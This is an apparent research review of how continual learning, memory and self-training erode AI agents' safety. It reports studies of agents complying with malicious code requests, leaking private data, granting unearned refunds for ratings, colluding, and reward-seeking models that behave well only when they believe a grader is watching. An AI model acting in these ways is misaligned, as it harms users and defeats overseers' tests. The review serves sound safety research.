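To test the effect of changing the weights, the researchers used Absolute-Zero, a method in which one model invents coding problems, tries to solve them, and runs the code to check its answers. They trained two Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters for 200 steps. Every ten steps, they gave each model harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test. The share of safe responses fell gradually, although the training problems contained nothing openly harmful. A finished Absolute-Zero model scored 59.5 percent for safety, at least three points below its starting level.

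One of the two models was a base version, not yet trained to act as an assistant. It had little safety training to undo, so its decline is weak evidence about commercial assistants. But Shao and colleagues also found declines in models with more training, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned from planning tasks. A computer-use agent that practised the parts of tasks it had failed began to carry out harmful instructions it had previously refused and to click on phishing sites it used to avoid.

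Changing the workflow had a similar effect without changing the weights. An optimiser spent 20 rounds rearranging a coding agent's steps to raise its score on ordinary programming problems. The agent's refusal rate for malicious code then fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4 to 83.1 percent. The new workflow looked harmless because it just wrote three answers and combined them. But Shao and colleagues found that the combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for a malicious request can be the most harmful one.

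Another test used 25 pairs of tasks in which agents could reuse a tool from the first task in the second, but doing so created a security risk. On average, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5 percent of cases. That figure alone does not show that learning made them less safe, because an agent writing a new tool for the second task might have made the same mistakes.

### Harmless memories and harmful requests

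Shao and colleagues tested how accumulated memory affects a coding agent's safety. The agent, built on the large open model Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through three rounds of real software repairs and distilled its attempts into strategies. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious code, with and without those strategies in its prompt. With the strategies, refusals fell from 159 (99.4 percent) to 87 (54.4 percent), and successful attacks rose from 1 (0.6 percent) to 33 (20.6 percent). The other 40 responses with the strategies were neither refusals nor successful attacks.

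The strategies were about fixing software, so it isn't obvious why they should weaken refusals. Any extra text might have had the same effect. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added meaningless filler to agents' prompts and found that refusal rates changed greatly in both directions. With 200,000 tokens of filler, GPT-4.1-nano's rate rose from about 5 percent to about 40 percent. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80 percent and fell to about 10 percent according to the abstract, or to about half its starting level according to the results section. In a related result, *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that failures to refuse became more common as models that handle both images and text made more tool calls. Repeating the original request before the final decision cut these failures by 7.6 percent, which suggests that the text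 in between had weakened the request's influence on the decision.

Shao and colleagues compared memories with no memories, so their result cannot exclude this explanation. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the missing control in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents first did harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household and stored lessons from them. On later tasks, they retrieved three stored items at each step. For the control, the researchers removed the retrieved items and added descriptive detail to the standing instructions until the prompt was as long as before. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, on a set of harmful browser tasks.

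| Model | Before learning | With retrieved memories | With other text of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Averaged over the five models, the memories added about 12 points and the other text added between one and two. In the household tests, the memories added 6.5 points and the other text made almost no difference. This is the best available evidence that the content of harmless memories, not just their length, makes agents less safe. However, the memories showed an agent completing tasks, while the other text was descriptive and sat among the standing instructions. Worked examples from another agent might have had the same effect, in which case the cause would be the examples and not the agent's own learning.

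With a fixed store of memories, the attack success rate rose for all seven models in all three safety tests. When the agents kept adding to the store, the rate rose sharply early on and stayed high. Zhao and colleagues found that safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps.

In many cases where an agent had behaved safely before learning and unsafely afterwards, its memory held a routine such as opening something and placing an object inside, which is harmless in most kitchens but dangerous in some situations. Because the stored examples are of tasks the agent finished successfully, they rarely show it when to stop.

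In other cases, the agent had simply learned the correct output format from the memory, so it could now complete a harmful task that it had previously bungled. This accounted for 18 to 39 percent of the changes in the household tests, depending on the model, with the highest share for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It makes an agent more dangerous without making it more willing to cause harm. Attack success rates reflect both ability and willingness, so they overstate how much an agent's willingness has changed.

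### Refunds that earn praise

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from accurate records. Suppose a customer-service agent stores what it did in each conversation and how the customer rated it. A customer with a late parcel gets an explanation and gives three stars. Another demands an unreasonable refund, gets it, and gives five. Later, someone asks when a parcel will arrive. The harness finds the most similar conversations and adds them to the prompt, and in these, refunds got higher ratings than explanations. The model follows that pattern and offers a refund the customer didn't ask for.

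Every record in this memory store is true, but the records leave out the cost of the refund, the shop's policy, and the fact that the delighted customer had been asking for money. This is the kind of reward hacking Cursor found in Composer, except that it happens through the prompt. A system that ranks memories by past reward, as MemRL does, could make the problem worse by moving the refund conversations to the top.

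Shao and colleagues tested this pattern with 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a history of actions and feedback, followed by a new request. An average of 71.8 percent of responses were unsafe across the models tested, which included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No responses were unsafe when the histories were left out. GPT-5 had the lowest rate of unsafe responses and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. In one medical case, the history favoured reassurance, and the agent told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths.

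The difference between 71.8 percent and zero is large, but the researchers wrote the histories by hand to contain a tempting pattern. The experiment shows that capable models follow such a pattern when their history contains one. It does not measure how often an agent in ordinary use would accumulate such a history. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the responses, including its own, though a human judged them too.

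In a more natural version, an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B handled 100 rounds of simulated customer service and wrote its own memories. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test queries. Its safety stayed stable until round 50 and had collapsed by round 60. The logs record that between those rounds, the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then began treating refunds as a way to get good ratings.

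Each test had only ten queries, so a single answer changes the score by ten points, and another run might have collapsed at a different point or not at all. Still, five tests in a row showed no sign of the coming collapse. The decline during self-training was gradual enough for regular testing to catch, but this collapse came from a single conversation.

Evidence about longer periods of use is scarce. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) projects that the success rate of drifting multi-agent systems falls from 87.3 to 50.6 percent, based on simulated histories of up to 1,847 interactions. The labels for what counted as correct were also synthetic, so the figures reflect the assumptions of a model and are not measurements of real agents.

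### When experience competes with training

In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied whether rewards a model receives during use can override habits that developers trained into it. They call the shift a tipping process because each successful departure from a trained habit makes the next one more likely. All their agents learned from the history in their prompts, and the weights stayed fixed during the tests.

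In the single-agent test, the agent solved mathematics problems either by reasoning directly, which subtracted 0.2 from its reward, or by using a coding tool, which subtracted 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. If the agent can solve an easy problem either way, direct reasoning earns a net 1.0 and the tool only 0.5. On a hard problem, the tool gives a higher expected reward if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points (the extra 0.5 deduction divided by 5.0).

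The agent first worked on up to five easy problems, with its choices and rewards added to the prompt, and then faced hard ones. The main model was the small Qwen3-4B. The researchers also trained two versions of it to use the tool when appropriate, one with GRPO and one with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows the results on the hard problems, in percent.

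| Model | Tool use, no history | Tool use, five easy problems | Accuracy, no history | Accuracy, five easy problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6 | 47.1 | 32.5 | 25.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2 | 24.8 | 54.8 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2 | 28.7 | 62.4 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3 | 17.2 | 59.2 | 45.2 |

The agents were right to skip the tool on easy problems, but they wrongly carried the habit over to hard ones, and the specially trained versions lost the most. The fall in tool use is large and fairly steady, while accuracy varies more. The DPO version, for example, scored 43.3 percent after two easy problems and 52.2 percent after three. Han and colleagues did not compare the history with neutral text of the same length, so part of the change could come from a longer prompt. A missed tool call is also not a safety failure in itself.

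One of the two group experiments was a game in which eight agents chose whether to collude. Each colluder's money grew by 20 percent if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20 percent if too few did. Agents that stayed out kept what they had. After each round, every agent saw the others' choices and the result. The researchers had trained two versions of Qwen3-8B not to collude, one with DPO and one with GRPO. When success required four colluders, the collusion rate was 76.8 percent for the untrained model, 57.1 percent for the DPO version and 35.7 percent for the GRPO version. The rates then climbed. In one run with the GRPO version, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. Agents cited the previous round's success as a reason to join.

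When success needed six or eight colluders, early attempts failed and collusion fell instead, often to almost nothing by the third round. The agents were learning what the game rewarded, and in half the settings this pushed them back towards their trained behaviour. The samples are also small. With seven versions of the game and eight agents in each, a rate like 76.8 percent probably comes from 56 decisions.

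In the other group experiment, eight agents negotiated over a number, with some assigned to raise it and the rest to lower it. For six rounds they made proposals, scored one another's, and learned how far the number had moved their way. Any proposal that did not push in the assigned direction counted as a role violation, even a proposal to leave the number unchanged, which many people would call a compromise. Agents in a small minority broke their roles most often, apparently because they kept getting poor feedback and began to copy the majority. Violations rose over the rounds for the plain Qwen3-4B model and for GPT-4.1-mini, but stayed low for a version trained with DPO. That is hard to reconcile with Han and colleagues' conclusion that current training methods offer only limited protection.

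### A learning assistant and its non-learning twin

Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABench*, used newer models and a setting closer to daily life. Their agent is a personal assistant with 89 files about a fictional user, covering email, calendars, finances, health and travel. After completing a task and receiving feedback, it can change one of three things:

- its instruction files, which set its policies and procedures;
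- its memory, including what it keeps and how it retrieves it;
- its tools and skills, which it can write or revise.

The benchmark has 48 sequences of tasks. Each combines one place where learning changes the agent, one of four areas of life and one of four kinds of harm. In a privacy violation, the agent gives someone more information than the task needs. In a contextual boundary collapse, it carries information, permissions or rules into a setting where they don't belong. Hallucination means presenting a guess as a fact, and guardrail erosion means skipping a confirmation or an authorisation. The agent learns during the first five tasks of a sequence. The researchers then switch learning off and give the agent five safety tests, each of which it can complete without causing harm. An otherwise identical agent that never learned takes the same tests.

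Across three models and 720 tests, the learning agents completed 47.2 percent of the tasks and their twins completed 35.7 percent. Completion rose by 2.5 to 33.8 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and place of change. It fell by 12.5 points for Kimi K2.5 with changes to tools, because the revised tools worked badly on other tasks. The learning agents had 316 safety failures and their twins had none. The table divides these failures in two ways.

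| Group | Failures in 240 tests | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 146 | 60.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 98 | 40.8% |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 72 | 30.0% |
| Changes to instructions | 93 | 38.8% |
| Changes to memory | 89 | 37.1% |
| Changes to tools and skills | 134 | 55.8% |

The stored changes are often easy to understand. In one sequence, Grok 4.3 saved a permanent rule to include the user's full insurance numbers in all administrative output. When the user later wanted to tell a friend that she might be late for dinner, the draft included her insurance numbers, bank account number and balance. The test message had asked for membership numbers and banking details, so the agent was partly following a bad request, but the twin stayed safe on the same message. In another sequence, the agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only if the caller asked it to. Such a fault can affect every task that uses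 the tool, which may be why tools had the highest failure rate.

### Searching for failures

The comparison of 316 failures with none does not estimate how often learning causes harm, because Das and colleagues searched for tests that would produce this contrast. For each sequence, they drafted twelve safety tests and kept five that the non-learning agent passed. A model then rewrote each test up to five times to try to find a version that the learning agent failed and the non-learning agent passed.

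A search like this would find cases where only the learning agent fails, even if learning had no effect. Suppose the learning agent and its twin each fail any test 20 percent of the time, independently. The chance of such a case is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16 percent, in one attempt and 1 − 0.84⁶, or about 65 percent, in at least one of six attempts. The researchers could then report only these cases, in which the twin never failed.

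Two more pieces of evidence make it unlikely that chance explains the whole result. A failure counted only if a judging model could trace it to something the agent had stored earlier, such as the rule about insurance numbers. Das and colleagues also report results for every test they tried, including those they discarded. Across all of these, the learning agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2 percent) and their twins failed 833 (24.3 percent). Only the learning agent failed in 514 attempts, and only the twin failed in 242. These two numbers should be close if learning had no effect.

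So learning can cause failures, and the experiment gives good reason to attribute them to the stored changes as a whole. It doesn't isolate the effect of any single change, which would require a twin that differs only in that change. The gap of eight percentage points can't be applied to everyday use, because the search started from tests that the twin had already passed and kept rewriting tests to make the learning agent fail. The frozen twins also failed some tests, so freezing an agent doesn't make it safe.

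Kimi K2.5 rewrote the tests, took them and judged the results, so its high failure rate may partly reflect its skill at finding its own weaknesses. The judging looks reasonably sound, since the safety judge missed no failures and raised two false alarms when checked against 70 human judgments.

### Misleading memories, accidental and planted

A memory store can also contain bad information from the outset. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a mixture of correct and misleading memories and tested them over three rounds, adding each response to the store. They used 108 question tests on subjects such as health, finance and privacy, and 83 workflow tests in which the agent used tools. A typical misleading memory is mostly accurate but leaves out a warning. For example, it might record that a medicine cured a headache but not who should avoid it. In half the runs,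 a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and criticised caution. The table shows the average percentage of unsafe responses, calculated from the nine models' individual results.

| Tests | User feedback | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | None | 76.2 | 77.5 | 75.2 |
| Questions | Biased towards risk | 76.2 | 84.2 | 85.5 |
| Workflows | None | 75.6 | 81.6 | 84.3 |
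| Workflows | Biased towards risk | 74.5 | 85.6 | 90.1 |

By the third round, the biased feedback had made results worse by about ten points in the question tests and six in the workflow tests.

Xie and colleagues also tested a few models without memory, which helps show how much memory contributed to the high starting rates. It made a large difference in the question tests, where Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 27.3 percent of the first-round questions without memory and 67.0 percent with it. In the workflow tests it made hardly any difference. Qwen3-32B's unsafe rate rose from 78.3 to 89.2 percent over the three rounds without memory, and from 77.1 to 89.2 percent with it. The rise in the workflow tests therefore seems to come mainly from later tasks being harder, not from the agent accumulating memories.

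Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the memories, and people reviewed them. So, as with the 40 refund-style cases, the experiment measures how agents react to bad memories, not how often they form them. GPT-5.2 judged the responses. Xie and colleagues report that it was 96.2 percent accurate on 50 hand-labelled responses, but that figure cannot be quite right, because 48 correct responses would be 96 percent and 49 would be 98 percent.

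Bad memories may also come from memory poisoning, in which an outsider deliberately plants harmful content that the agent will later retrieve. Das and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can do this through normal interaction with the agent alone. Restricting who can edit the memory files is therefore not enough, because the agent itself writes the harmful entry. Planted entries can also be hard to recognise. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a test of experience that is useful where the agent acquired it and harmful elsewhere. The insurance rule in SEABench had the same property, and it came from an honest user, so an auditor reading the entry might not be able to tell sabotage from ordinary overgeneralisation.

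### Where safety held or improved

Memory can also make an agent safer. When Zhao and colleagues also let their agents store refusals of harmful tasks, the attack success rate rose much less, but the agents completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they began refusing some of those too. The survey describes EchoSafe, a system for models that handle images, which stores reflections in memory and uses them to adapt safety decisions. The survey treats EchoSafe as evidence that memory can support safety, not as a guarantee for agents in general.

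Weight updates have produced mixed results. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) applied TTRL to five small models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. TTRL rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority answer. The researchers measured attack success on three sets of harmful prompts before and after training the models on competition mathematics. It changed by six percentage points or less in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt set, and fell from 35 to 5 percent in the other.

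The researchers then mixed harmful requests into the mathematics problems. Attack success fell in 13 of the 15 combinations, stayed level in one, and rose in one, from 82 to 94 percent. TTRL strengthens whatever answer wins the vote, and in most combinations that was a refusal. Refusals also tend to end in the same few words, so they match one another more easily than harmful answers do. If a model mostly complies with harmful requests, TTRL can strengthen compliance instead, as it did in the one combination where attack success rose.

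The training that made the models safer also left them worse at mathematics than training on mathematics alone, and one model began responding that a problem was a classic whose answer was 0. Some of the safety improvement may therefore reflect a model repeating stock phrases. More worryingly, when Khattar and colleagues added 50 harmless instruction-following requests instead of the harmful ones, all three models they report complied with harmful requests more often. This is probably their most relevant experiment for an assistant that learns from everyday requests.

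Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, found that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, such as correct answers in mathematics or working code, maintained or improved safety on five sets of harmful prompts. They also offer a theory of when this should happen. Let *r* be one way of responding to a prompt, *g*(*r*) its chance of earning the reward, and *s*(*r*) its chance of being safe. As in JitRL, the best policy under a penalty for moving away from the original, here of strength β, multiplies the original probability of *r* by

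*w*(*r*) = exp(*g*(*r*)/β)

and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The resulting change in average safety is

Cov(*s*, *w*) / average of *w*,

where the covariance in the numerator is positive if safe responses tend to earn more reward and negative if they earn less. If safety and reward are unrelated, it is zero and safety stays the same.

In the refund agent's case, safety and reward are related. Suppose that before learning the agent is equally likely to explain or to refund, only explaining is safe, only a refund earns the reward, and β is 1. The weights are then 1 for explaining and *e*, about 2.72, for a refund. Learning lowers the probability of explaining from 50 percent to 1/3.72, or about 27 percent. If both actions had earned the same reward, the probability would have stayed at 50 percent.

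But the theory treats each prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for every prompt. Training on mathematics can therefore change how the model answers a harmful request, even if no reward depends on that answer. This matters because Absolute-Zero also rewards code that a program can check, and Shao and colleagues found that it made models less safe. Both studies included 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, but an Absolute-Zero model writes its own problems, while Cho and colleagues used existing ones and stopped their own training runs early. The two groups also used different safety tests, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results.

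*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) shows most directly how much the training reward affects safety. Its tasks tempt an agent to exceed its permissions but can always be completed within them. Under restricted permissions, the starting model completed the task safely in 72.9 percent of attempts. Training that rewarded only task success lowered this rate to 25.0 percent, while training the same starting model with a penalty for breaking the rules raised it to 91.7 percent. The penalty depended on a program that could detect every violation, which is easier to build for a constructed task than for a personal assistant writing to the user's friends.

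## What a test before release can predict

A clean test of a frozen model supports a precise claim. Suppose testers draw 3,000 tasks at random from the kind of work the agent will do, run them independently and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5 percent and solving gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

If an agent completes 3,000 test tasks without a failure, the testers can say with 95 percent confidence that it fails on at most 0.1 percent of such tasks. This follows from the "rule of three", which puts the limit at about 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure. An agent that passes this test and handles 10,000 such tasks a day could still fail ten times a day.

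The claim holds only while the agent's policy and its mix of tasks stay the same. Learning changes the policy, so the 0.1 percent limit needs an allowance for how much the policy has changed.

### How far the failure rate can rise

Let *P* give the probability of every possible episode for the tested agent, and let *Q* give the same for the agent after learning, with the same mix of tasks. The total variation distance between them is

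TV = ½ × the sum over all episodes of |*Q*(episode) − *P*(episode)|.

Both sets of probabilities add up to one, so whatever some episodes gain, others lose. The sum counts each gain and the matching loss, and halving it gives the amount of probability that has moved. In the worst case, all of it has moved from successful episodes to failures. Therefore

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + TV.

Nobody can list every possible episode, but testers with access to both versions can estimate the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*, which appeared in the JitRL formula. They run the new agent and average log(*Q*/*P*) over the episodes it produces. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then gives

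TV ≤ √(*D*/2),

with *D* in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If *D* is 0.02 nats per episode, TV is at most √0.01 = 0.1. The bound therefore allows a rise of up to 10 percentage points, and an agent that passed with a limit of 0.1 percent now has a limit of 10.1 percent. Spread over an episode of 2,000 tokens, a divergence of 0.02 averages only 0.00001 nats per token.

For rare failures, this worst case is much too pessimistic. A divergence of 0.02 can raise a probability by 10 points only if it is already near one half, as in a rise from 45 to 55 percent. A tighter limit comes from applying the definition of *D* to just two outcomes, failure and success. If the failure rate goes from *p* to *q*, then

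*q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) ≤ *D*.

With *p* = 0.001 and *D* = 0.02, *q* can be at most about 1.2 percent. That is far below 10.1 percent, but still twelve times the limit the testers certified.

Even the tighter limit describes a worst case, in which the whole effect of learning is to make failures more likely. This rarely happens. An assistant that learns to stop using bold text may be no more dangerous than before, but *D* is large because the probability of almost everything it writes has changed. An auditor who relied on *D* alone would stop many harmless updates.

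A small *D* can also hide a dangerous change because it is an average over tasks. If learning reverses the agent's behaviour on one task in a thousand and leaves the rest unchanged, TV is at most 0.001. That one task could be a request for malicious code, so testers need to measure the change on dangerous requests separately.

### Small updates and new tasks

After several updates, the total variation distance from the tested version can be as large as the sum of the distances for each update. An update of 0.0002 nats allows a change of at most one percentage point. A model replaced every five hours goes through about 34 updates a week, so even if each were that small, the limit on the total change would rise by 34 points.

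Updates in different directions partly cancel, but a fixed reward tends to keep pushing the model in the same direction. In that case, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of updates, so ten equal steps of 0.0002 nats produce about 0.02 nats, rather than their sum of 0.002. Each version would still look almost identical to the one before, so testers should compare it with the last version that passed the full test.

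A change in the mix of tasks adds further uncertainty. If 5 percent of the agent's work is now of a kind the test did not include, the failure rate can be up to 5 points higher. With the Pinsker allowance, the limit becomes 0.1 + 10 + 5 = 15.1 percent. Frozen models face new tasks too, but a learning agent probably gets more of them, because people give harder work to an agent that has improved.

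### Following one trait

The bounds say how bad a change could be. With access to both versions, a tester can also calculate what happened to a particular trait. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, use an exact formula for this. Let *s* score how strongly a response shows the trait, and let ω be the response's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The change in the trait's average level is

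Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*).

For example, suppose 10 percent of an agent's answers flatter the user, and an update multiplies the probability of each of those answers by 1.2. The covariance is 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02, so flattery rises to 12 percent. The formula is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes a trait's average from one generation to the next. Cho and colleagues' theory of safety under reinforcement learning contains the same covariance, but it uses an idealised policy, whereas Soubki and colleagues use measured changes in probability.

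They tested the formula on a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which learned to answer multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a hint from the user, and the reward, which was always accurate, depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the training hints were right at least half the time, this reward taught the model to defer to the user, and it followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. When they were right 10 or 25 percent of the time, the hints had almost no effect by the end of training. With four options, a hint that is right half the time beats guessing, so following it was probably a good way for a weak model to earn reward.

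The formula's estimate was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition. But the formula explains a change only after the new version exists, and only for a trait that someone has thought to score. A second experiment, on features inside a larger model, came closer to forecasting. Features that correlated with high reward at the start of training generally grew stronger, while those that correlated with low reward generally weakened. The early correlation indicated the direction of the change but not its size.

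Predicting how training on one trait will affect others is even harder. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes a contest to predict the results of training a model to have more or less of each of 24 tendencies. A forecast with no information would score zero, and the highest possible score was about 0.85. The best entries scored about 0.3, or 0.36 under a more lenient way of counting blanks. Developers can therefore predict side effects to some extent, but not nearly well enough to skip testing the updated agent.

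### How evaluations expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to illustrate the practical problem. Testers find that it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. After release, it updates its weights from customers' reactions. Within six months, the testers' findings may be out of date even if nobody has attacked CodeBot.

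CodeBot may have learned exploitation techniques from security researchers who had good reasons to discuss them. Its refusals may also have weakened. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 of every 100 people who object to a refusal have a legitimate purpose. A model that learns from user satisfaction will learn to give way to objections, including those from the other five. CodeBot might also come to recognise testers' formal, systematic questions and answer them more cautiously. Frequent retesting could make this worse, because the tests become part of the experience the model learns from. Testers can reduce the risk by switching learning off during the test, as Das and colleagues did in SEABench.

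An evaluation of an agent that keeps learning loses validity, but not always steadily. The Initiative writes that such an evaluation has a half-life, which captures the loss but suggests a steady decline. The safety of the customer-service agent that learned to give refunds collapsed suddenly, with no earlier decline. What an agent has learned since its last test is therefore a better guide to whether the results still hold than how much time has passed.

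The Initiative limits its argument to changes in weights, which are harder to reverse than stored text. But stored text can also make an evaluation out of date. Stored strategies made Shao and colleagues' coding agent refuse far fewer malicious requests.

The Initiative proposes a drift bound, a limit on how far a system may move from its tested state before a new evaluation starts automatically. A divergence such as *D* could measure this movement, but regulators would also have to test for specific dangerous behaviours, because *D* is too sensitive to changes in style and can miss rare but serious changes in behaviour.

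### Bounded, legible and shared updates

A test before release goes out of date faster for some learning agents than for others. Subramani, Arike and colleagues distinguish updates in several ways in their essay series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*. The essay on safety, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, treats each distinction as a matter of degree.

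- Updates are bounded if they can move the agent only a limited distance from the version that developers tested. Unbounded updates can move it any distance.
- Updates are legible if people can read what the agent has learned, as with lessons stored in plain text. Changes to weights are usually opaque, though researchers may find ways to interpret some of them.
- Updates are shared if many copies of the agent use the same memory or weights. Otherwise each copy learns on its own.

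According to the essay, unbounded, opaque updates are much more dangerous than bounded, legible ones, and opaque memories shared by many copies are a further risk. MEMOPILOT's notes are short, readable and private to one player. Composer's weight changes are opaque and reach every customer, although Cursor tests each version first.

Limiting the size of an agent's memory isn't enough to bound its behaviour. A single stored rule led the SEABench assistant to send a user's insurance numbers to a friend. Anyone who wants to bound an agent's behaviour has to measure it directly instead of relying on the size of its memory.

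### How an agent's goals could change

The essay describes three routes by which learning could change what an agent pursues. Existing experiments support the first much better than the others.

The first is training that nobody has curated. Before release, developers choose the training tasks and can remove those that reward deceit. After release, the agent learns from whatever work people give it and is under pressure to succeed at it. Subramani and colleagues compare this with salespeople, who often become better at manipulation, and hourly workers, who may become less honest about their time. They cite the simulated student that trained OpenClaw-RL as an example of a poor incentive. The refund agent's customer ratings are another.

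The second route is reflection. An agent might try to reconcile its many values by treating them as cases of something simpler, a process the researcher Richard Ngo calls value systematization. Ngo's main example is a person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian who cares mainly about maximising welfare. The result can be admirable, as when someone extends moral concern to animals, or terrible, as when someone decides that mass killing is justified because it would end suffering.

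Subramani and colleagues think several things could lead an agent to reflect in this way. It might find that being helpful conflicts with being honest and rank one above the other. It might face a situation where people have no settled preferences for it to follow. Developers may also encourage reflection, as Anthropic does when it says it wants Claude to endorse its values after careful thought. An agent with a lasting memory can store its conclusions and act on them later.

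The essay acknowledges that some other researchers doubt agents would reflect on their goals like this. An agent can question whether a step is worth taking without questioning its overall purpose. The essay's argument rests mainly on comparisons with human thinkers, and none of the before-and-after safety experiments tested it. But if an agent recorded its conclusions in text, researchers would at least have that text to test.

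The third route is spread between copies. Copies of a model can currently influence each other only indirectly. For example, some chatbot personas have persuaded users to post text online that helps other people bring out the same persona. If copies shared a memory or weight updates, they could influence each other without human intermediaries. The essay cites Alex Mallen's argument that goals involving long-term influence are especially likely to spread, because an agent with such goals has a reason to pass them on. The routes can also reinforce one another, since a bad habit learned during work could become a general goal through reflection and then spread to other copies.

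Readable memory has a disadvantage, because an agent that keeps everything it has learned in text files can copy them to a new agent far more easily than it could steal a model's weights. Subramani and colleagues still worry more about opaque shared memories, because people would have more trouble noticing what was spreading.

### Safety training is no longer last

Developers of frozen models can make safety training one of the last changes before release, then test the result. Subramani and colleagues call this the last-mover advantage. A learning agent keeps changing with experience after its safety training, which can undo some of that training. *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a keynote at the 2025 CoLLAS conference, makes the related point that many alignment techniques assume a single, unchanging base model.

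Testing in advance also becomes less realistic. Developers can run a frozen model through thousands of invented situations, but an agent that has been in use for six months has a memory shaped by the particular events of those months. Developers could generate a synthetic memory of the same size, but it would be much harder to give it the same sort of connected history, in which one decision led to the next. They could test copies of the agent at intervals during use, but this would cost a lot.

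Filtering training data is also somewhat less useful when an agent keeps learning after release. A developer can remove dangerous material, such as details of weapons, before training a model, but the agent may meet the same material later and remember it. An attacker could supply it one piece at a time, so that no single piece looks alarming. A company that offers fine-tuning, by contrast, can inspect a customer's entire dataset at once. If the agent's memory is text, a filter can at least check what it kept.

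### When training favours reward-seeking

A test can also mislead if the agent behaves well because it expects someone to grade it. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking. A model that sees how to cheat on a coding test, but holds back because a grader would probably notice, is reward-seeking without reward hacking. It behaves as the developers wanted, but could stop doing so once it believed that nobody was checking.

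Ordinary tests cannot distinguish such a model from one that wants to do the job properly, because both give the same answers while the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed what the model believed about the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account, the same researchers define the result as

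grader gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader favours it − rate when the grader opposes it,

with the other authority taking the opposite side each time.

They applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not finish the task without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

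| Version of o3 | Grader believed to reward finishing | Grader believed to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Someone who tested the late version while it believed that graders reward honesty would have seen a 9 percent failure rate and judged it fairly trustworthy. The grader's influence also tended to grow over training in 14 coding tests, although the trend varied from test to test.

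How much reward-seeking a training run produces probably depends on the model and the run. Meinke, one of the paper's authors, now writes that models in general tend to become reward-seeking. But in December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the paper's finding on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

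*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explain what might make the difference. It compares reward-seeking, which involves reasoning about the grader, with local skills, which earn reward in one training environment without any thought of reward. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it works better from the start or improves faster. With many environments, the outcome also depends on how much practice in one environment helps in the others. Suppose that practice in reasoning about the grader carries over to every other environment at a tenth of its strength, and practice in a local skill at a hundredth (again, the numbers are invented). With 100 environments, reward-seeking improves 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 times as fast as it would in a single environment, and a local skill 1.99 times as fast. More varied training would therefore favour reward-seeking, even in a model that rarely thought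 about graders at first.

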